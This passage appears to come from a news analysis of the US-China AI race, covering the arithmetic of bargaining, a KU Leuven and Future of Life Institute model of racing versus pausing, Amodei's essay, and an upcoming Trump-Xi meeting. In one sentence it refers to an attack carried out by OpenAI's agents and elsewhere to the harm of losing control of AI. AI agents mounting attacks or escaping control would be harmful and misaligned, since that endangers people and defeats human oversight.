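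The high value leaders place on winning makes a bargain even harder to reach. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter," according to The New Indian Express. If each side would lose 10 units by racing and the prize is worth 100, the deals that both prefer to racing span 20% of the prize. If both value the prize at 1,000 and the losses stay the same, those deals span only 2% of it, so a much smaller disagreement about who is ahead is enough to rule out a deal.

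Sinha's column cites a model of such a race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The model has four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the doubt about whether the prize exists. Sinha thinks Amodei's essay assumes the last outcome. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, evidence from incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents could do more to bring China into a slowdown than a better estimate of the lead. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on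 sharing incident data with Beijing.

After Shenzhen, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters listed the unfinished business for that meeting as a set of tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce.
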